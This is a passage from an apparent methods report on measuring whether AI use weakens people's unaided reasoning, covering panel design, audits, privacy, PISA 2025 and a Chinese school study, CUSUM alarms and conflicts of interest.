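Asking people to explain their reasoning may not reveal what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often explain their choices with plausible theories about themselves. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. Similarly, the analyst might say that the evidence on air quality persuaded her when the order of points in her assistant's summary had swayed her.

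Asking an analyst to think aloud makes her less likely to justify her conclusion after the fact, because she speaks before she has one to defend. But thinking aloud can't reveal influences she hasn't noticed, and people often don't notice how AI suggestions influence them. Experiments can detect these influences. For example, if researchers randomly changed the order of points in an AI-written summary and analysts' recommendations changed with it, the order must have mattered, whatever reasons the analysts gave.

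People may also work more carefully when they know they are being recorded. If this effect stayed constant, it would cancel out when researchers compared the two years. But suppose being recorded leads the analyst to open three extra sources in year 0, and only one in year 3 because she has become used to it. The audit would show a fall of two sources even if her everyday habits had not changed. Recording some analysts for the first time in year 3 would help researchers distinguish this fading effect from a real change in habits.

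Logs also omit anything the analyst does away from the logged computer. She may test an argument on a colleague, read a printed report or consult a second assistant on her phone. Logs also can't show whether she read a source she opened. Researchers could observe more of her work in a supervised room with a single computer, but they would learn less about her everyday habits.

### Who may see the records

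A record of an analyst's reasoning can be more private than her conclusion. It may contain doubts about her employer's policy, basic mistakes, and opinions she briefly considered and rejected. A manager could use such records to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Analysts who feared this would either refuse to take part or change their reasoning to look good on the record, and both would bias the results.

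Sharma and colleagues protected users by having software group similar conversations and summarize each group, without showing researchers the raw text. Privacy rules also limited them to single conversations, so they could not tell whether a user became more deferential over several months, which a study of drift needs to measure.

Deleting recordings after coding would protect participants, but researchers could not then code both years by the same standard, or check an early result after discovering a bias in the coding model. They could partly solve this by treating staged tasks and everyday work differently. Volunteers could write memos about an invented city, and an independent archive could keep those recordings for the length of the study. For everyday work, software on the analyst's computer could count the sources she opened and the claims she checked, and send researchers only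 the totals. Her colleagues' names and messages, which may appear in her chats without their consent, would then stay on her computer.

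## Combining the measures in a long-running monitoring programme

A change in any one of the measures discussed so far could have several explanations. Taking several measures from the same people narrows them down, because most rival causes should affect some measures more than others.

### A panel of 4,000

Suppose a national statistics office draws a random sample of 4,000 adults in 2027, including the transport analyst, and follows them for ten years. Each person spends about two hours a year at a supervised test centre, with half the sample tested in spring and half in autumn. At the earlier price of £50 each, the tests cost £200,000 a year, plus the cost of writing questions and running audits.

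The main test has 40 reasoning questions, which people answer without AI. Ten of these come from a fixed set of 40 anchor questions. The office uses the whole set at every sitting but gives each person a different ten each year, so nobody sees the same anchor twice within four years, which limits practice effects. If an anchor leaks, people will suddenly do better on it than on the other anchors, and the office can drop it. The other 30 questions rotate, with ten new ones each year. Each year 400 newcomers join, to replace people who leave and to show how much the others have gained from practice.

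Everyone also does 15 minutes of comparison tasks that AI should not affect, such as remembering the order of a row of shapes. Few people hand such tasks to a chatbot, but tiredness or lack of effort would lower their scores. Participants then state their positions on a few policy questions and explain their reasons in their own words. An AI assistant becomes available only after that, for one final task.

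Participants who consent install software that logs which assistants and model versions they use, for how long and for what kinds of request. The software sends only totals to the office. People who refuse can stay in the panel, since those who accept logging may not be typical. Every third year, 200 participants also do a reasoning-path audit.

People still choose how much AI they use, so the office would also need some random variation in exposure, for instance from a developer's holdout group.

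### Reading the measures together

| Joint pattern | Likeliest reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reasoning down, comparison tasks steady | People practise reasoning less because AI does it for them | Something else has weakened a skill that only the reasoning test needs, such as reading |
| Everything down together | People try less hard on the test | AI use has weakened attention in general, including on the comparison tasks |
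| Unaided reasoning up, comparison tasks steady | People have learned from AI | Questions have leaked |
| Positions steady, reasons converging | People get their reasons from similar AI summaries | A court ruling or news story gave everyone the same reason |
| Aided performance up, unaided unchanged | The assistants have improved | Practice effects hide a loss of unaided skill |
| Aided performance up, unaided down | People hand over work that used to keep them in practice | People who were losing interest in the work turned to AI |
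| Unaided reasoning steady, fewer claims checked in audits | A habit has weakened but the ability remains | Assistants make fewer errors, so checking is less worthwhile |

The office should publish such a table before the first results, because any pattern is easy to explain afterwards. It should also define "steady". Suppose reasoning scores fall by 0.07 SD and comparison-task scores by 0.03 SD, each with a standard error of 0.03. Only the fall in reasoning is statistically significant, which seems to match the first pattern. But the two falls differ by 0.04 SD, with a standard error of about 0.042, so everything may have fallen together.

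PISA 2025 comes close to that second pattern, with the lowest OECD averages on record in all three subjects. In *PISA 2025*, Schleicher (2026) reports that students said they made less effort on the test than students did in 2018 and 2022. Cases of "hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 per cent. Low effort may not fully explain the decline, since reading scores have fallen by 14 points since 2022 and science scores by only 3.

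Schleicher also compares the results with PIRLS, a reading test for primary-school children, and finds that most of the PISA falls in reading followed earlier falls in PIRLS. Both PIRLS rounds he uses, from 2016 and 2021, took place before ChatGPT was released. He says that the PISA data do not explain the decline. However, on the day the PISA results were published, Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, listed "excessive use of AI" among the causes in *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026).

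### Better homework and worse exams

The field study in China that Contractor and Reyes cite, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), fits the pattern in which aided performance rises and unaided performance falls. It used 30 months of records on 26,811 students at nine secondary schools in one county, and applied difference-in-differences with students who never started using AI as the control group.

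Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were up by 18 per cent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were down by 20 per cent. Their scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24 and 18 per cent respectively, though these losses took about two years to appear in full. About four-fifths of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. Exam scores fell only slightly among AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users.

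The parallel-trends assumption could fail here. A student who loses interest in school might start copying homework from a chatbot and stop revising in the same month, which would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect on learning. The starting dates may also be inaccurate because they come from a survey at the end of the period, although teachers had told students to look up when they had registered for each AI tool.

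The estimated losses are very large. The fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 SD of students' average marks across subjects, or about 0.7 SD of marks within one subject, which is the more usual measure. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46 per cent of students in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. If each of them had lost 0.7 SD, the OECD average would have fallen by about 32 points, far more than it did in any subject between 2022 and 2025.

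This is only a rough check, because PISA does not test recently taught lessons and many students use AI lightly. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that students in the Chinese study who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for those who used it for five hours or more. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

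The Decoder also explains why few people noticed. Most teachers see a student in only one subject, where a 20 per cent drop is not unusual. The estimated effect on the county's average took until June 2025 to reach about 10 per cent, because many students had only recently started using AI.

### A running alarm

Testing for a significant fall after every sitting raises the risk of a false positive, but waiting ten years for one final test would delay any response. Factories face a similar problem when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment, and many use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to detect it. The office would first express each result as a shortfall:

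shortfall = (baseline average − current average) / standard error

It would then update a running sum:

new sum = old sum + shortfall − allowance, or 0 if the result is negative

The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a fixed limit. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and the reset at zero stops a few good sittings from delaying the response to a later decline. A second sum does the same for gains. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift one wants to detect, which is 0.5 for a lasting shortfall of 1 standard error. With that shortfall, the sum grows by an average of 0.5 per sitting and reaches a limit of 4 after eight sittings, or four years.

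Real results would be noisier, as in this invented series, whose average shortfall is close to 1:

| Sitting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The alarm goes off at the eighth sitting, although no single shortfall reached 2 standard errors. A rule that required a single shortfall of 3 standard errors would have only a 2.3 per cent chance of detecting this decline at each sitting. Detection would take an average of 44 sittings, or 22 years.

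With gradual drift, the shortfall grows from one sitting to the next. If the standard error is 0.03 SD, most of it link error, a decline of 0.02 SD a year adds a third of a standard error to the shortfall at each sitting. Without noise, the sum would reach 4 at the sixth sitting, after three years.

### False alarms

Any alarm will eventually go off by chance. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, calculates that a two-sided CUSUM, which detects shifts in either direction, gives a false alarm every 465 periods on average with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. It detects a lasting shift of 1 standard error after an average of 10.4 periods. Lowering the limit to 4 shortens these averages to about 168 and 8.4 periods.

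At two sittings a year, an alarm on one measure would go off falsely every 168 sittings on average, or once in 84 years. If the office ran separate alarms on ten unrelated measures, one of them would give a false alarm about every eight years. Raising the alarm limit to 5 would extend this to 23 years, but detecting a real shift would take about one year longer.

The office has to fix the limit before it sees any results. In the invented series, the sum was 3.1 at the seventh sitting. Someone who wanted to show harm could then have argued for a limit of 3, which gives a false alarm about every 59 sittings, and someone who wanted to avoid bad news could have argued for 5 a sitting later. SAS, another software company, describes choosing the allowance and the limit together, based on how long the chart should run without a false alarm and how quickly it should detect a real shift.

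These calculations also assume that errors at different sittings are independent, but an error in the baseline affects every later shortfall. If the baseline were 1 standard error too high by chance, the alarm would go off after about eight sittings even if nobody's reasoning had changed. Averaging the first four sittings would halve this error, and the allowance would then absorb it. But this takes two years, and any drift during that time would become part of the baseline.

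An alarm shows that a measure has moved but not why, so the office would first check for leaked questions and changes in who takes part, then look at the comparison tasks and the other measures.

### What existing programmes measure

PISA 2025 asked students how often they used chatbots to summarise a text, research a new topic, draft a writing assignment or help them learn. Students who used AI for the first three tasks scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not. Those who used it weekly to help them learn scored about the same as non-users. Students who used AI at least weekly to draft assignments scored 36 points lower in New Zealand but 24 points higher in Thailand. Schleicher warns that AI use may not have caused these gaps, since struggling students may rely on AI more.

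PISA tests a different group of 15-year-olds each time, so it can't follow individuals, and it can't show how AI affects adults at work because it doesn't test them. It now has a four-year cycle, with the next round in 2029. A running alarm based on PISA would be very slow, because eight rounds would take 32 years. The OECD will publish the full results of a separate PISA assessment, Learning in the Digital World, in May 2027 (OECD, 2026).

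Estonia comes closer to a national cohort. Its AI Leap programme (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) gives upper-secondary students a learning app, and the University of Tartu leads a study of the effects with Stanford University and OpenAI. In the first year, 154 of 156 eligible schools joined (TI-Hüpe, 2026), which leaves almost no schools for comparison. In spring 2026, 71 per cent of the teachers surveyed said they had changed homework because of AI, so even students who never open the app may learn differently.

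The Estonian study uses measures that OpenAI developed with Tartu and Stanford. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes software that identifies learning moments in conversations, grades them, and tracks changes in persistence and planning. Students also take standard tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after their period of access. The study covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 but lasts only several months.

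The same article reports a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams with either ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer, or ordinary online resources. Study mode raised microeconomics scores by about 15 per cent but had no clear effect on neuroscience scores. OpenAI acknowledges that such short trials can't show whether gains last.

Yang and colleagues recommend changes to AI systems, to how people interact with them, and to institutions and incentives. They argue that it may be critical to act before society's capacity to reason well has eroded. They also expect persuasion, offloading and feedback loops to amplify one another, which is a reason to measure skill and belief diversity in the same people. If people who lose the habit of checking sources also become easier to persuade, studying the two effects separately could underestimate their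 combined harm.

### Late baselines and unusual non-users

A panel that starts in 2027 can't measure what AI did before then. In Pew surveys reported in Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*, the share of American teenagers who used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13 per cent in 2023 to 26 per cent in 2024. The latest figure is 54 per cent, though that question covered all chatbots, not just ChatGPT. If early users' reasoning scores fell by 0.1 SD in their first two years of use and then stabilised, the panel would show no change.

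Old records can supply part of the missing baseline. The Chinese study had earlier data to compare against because schools had stored exam scores from before most students used AI. The statistics office could also give its panel unpublished questions from surveys conducted before 2022, or recruit children who have not yet started using AI.

People who don't use AI will also become harder to find and less like everyone else. In the Chinese county, about 20 per cent of students reported no AI use by June 2025. If only 5 per cent of the panel were non-users, there would be 200 of them. With a retest correlation of 0.8, the smallest detectable difference between their change and everyone else's would be about 0.13 SD, which drift would take more than six years to produce. Even a clear difference might have more to do with their reasons for avoiding AI, such as a religious objection or an outdoor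 job, than with the effects of AI.

### Whether to withhold AI

Random assignment would solve the problem of unusual non-users, but withholding AI for years could disadvantage people in school or at work, and would be especially hard to justify if AI turned out to help them. Schleicher makes the opposite objection, that schools are giving AI to millions of children without the trials that a new vaccine would need. Introducing AI in some schools a year earlier than in others would partly meet both objections if the order were random.

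Researchers could also let everyone use AI and offer a random half of participants a free subscription and training. Nobody has to go without AI, but this design needs a very large sample. Suppose the offer raises the share of regular users from 60 to 80 per cent, and regular use lowers unaided scores by 0.10 SD. The two groups' average scores would then differ by only 0.02 SD. Detecting that difference takes 39,000 people per group, as calculated earlier, or 14,000 with a good baseline test. A school system or a developer could run a trial that large, but a panel of 4,000 is too small.

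### Gaming and conflicts of interest

Once people know how a programme measures reasoning, they may raise the score without improving the reasoning. Schools could drill students on published questions. If the audit counted how many sources people opened, a developer could have its assistant open them automatically. To limit this, the office could publish questions only after retiring them, and publish national results without ranking schools or products. It would still have to disclose its general methods so that others could check its work.

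OpenAI's measures create a related problem, because the company also intends to use the results to improve its models. If it trains a model to score well with its own learning graders, a higher grade is no longer independent evidence that students learned more. Showing that would require tests not used in training.

Developers hold the most detailed records of AI use, and they have a commercial interest in the findings. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* names eight national partners, including Greece, Kazakhstan and Jordan, and says that their deployments begin as research partnerships using OpenAI's measurement suite. In Estonia, University of Tartu researchers helped OpenAI build the app, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, and the university leads the study of its effects. These arrangements leave few people in a position to challenge the results, though they do not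 show that anyone has biased them.

A statistics office could let developers supply logs and run holdouts without giving them control over the anchor questions, test scores or final analysis. Governments and teachers' unions may also prefer particular results, so the office should agree the alarm limits and the table of readings with all of them before the first sitting.
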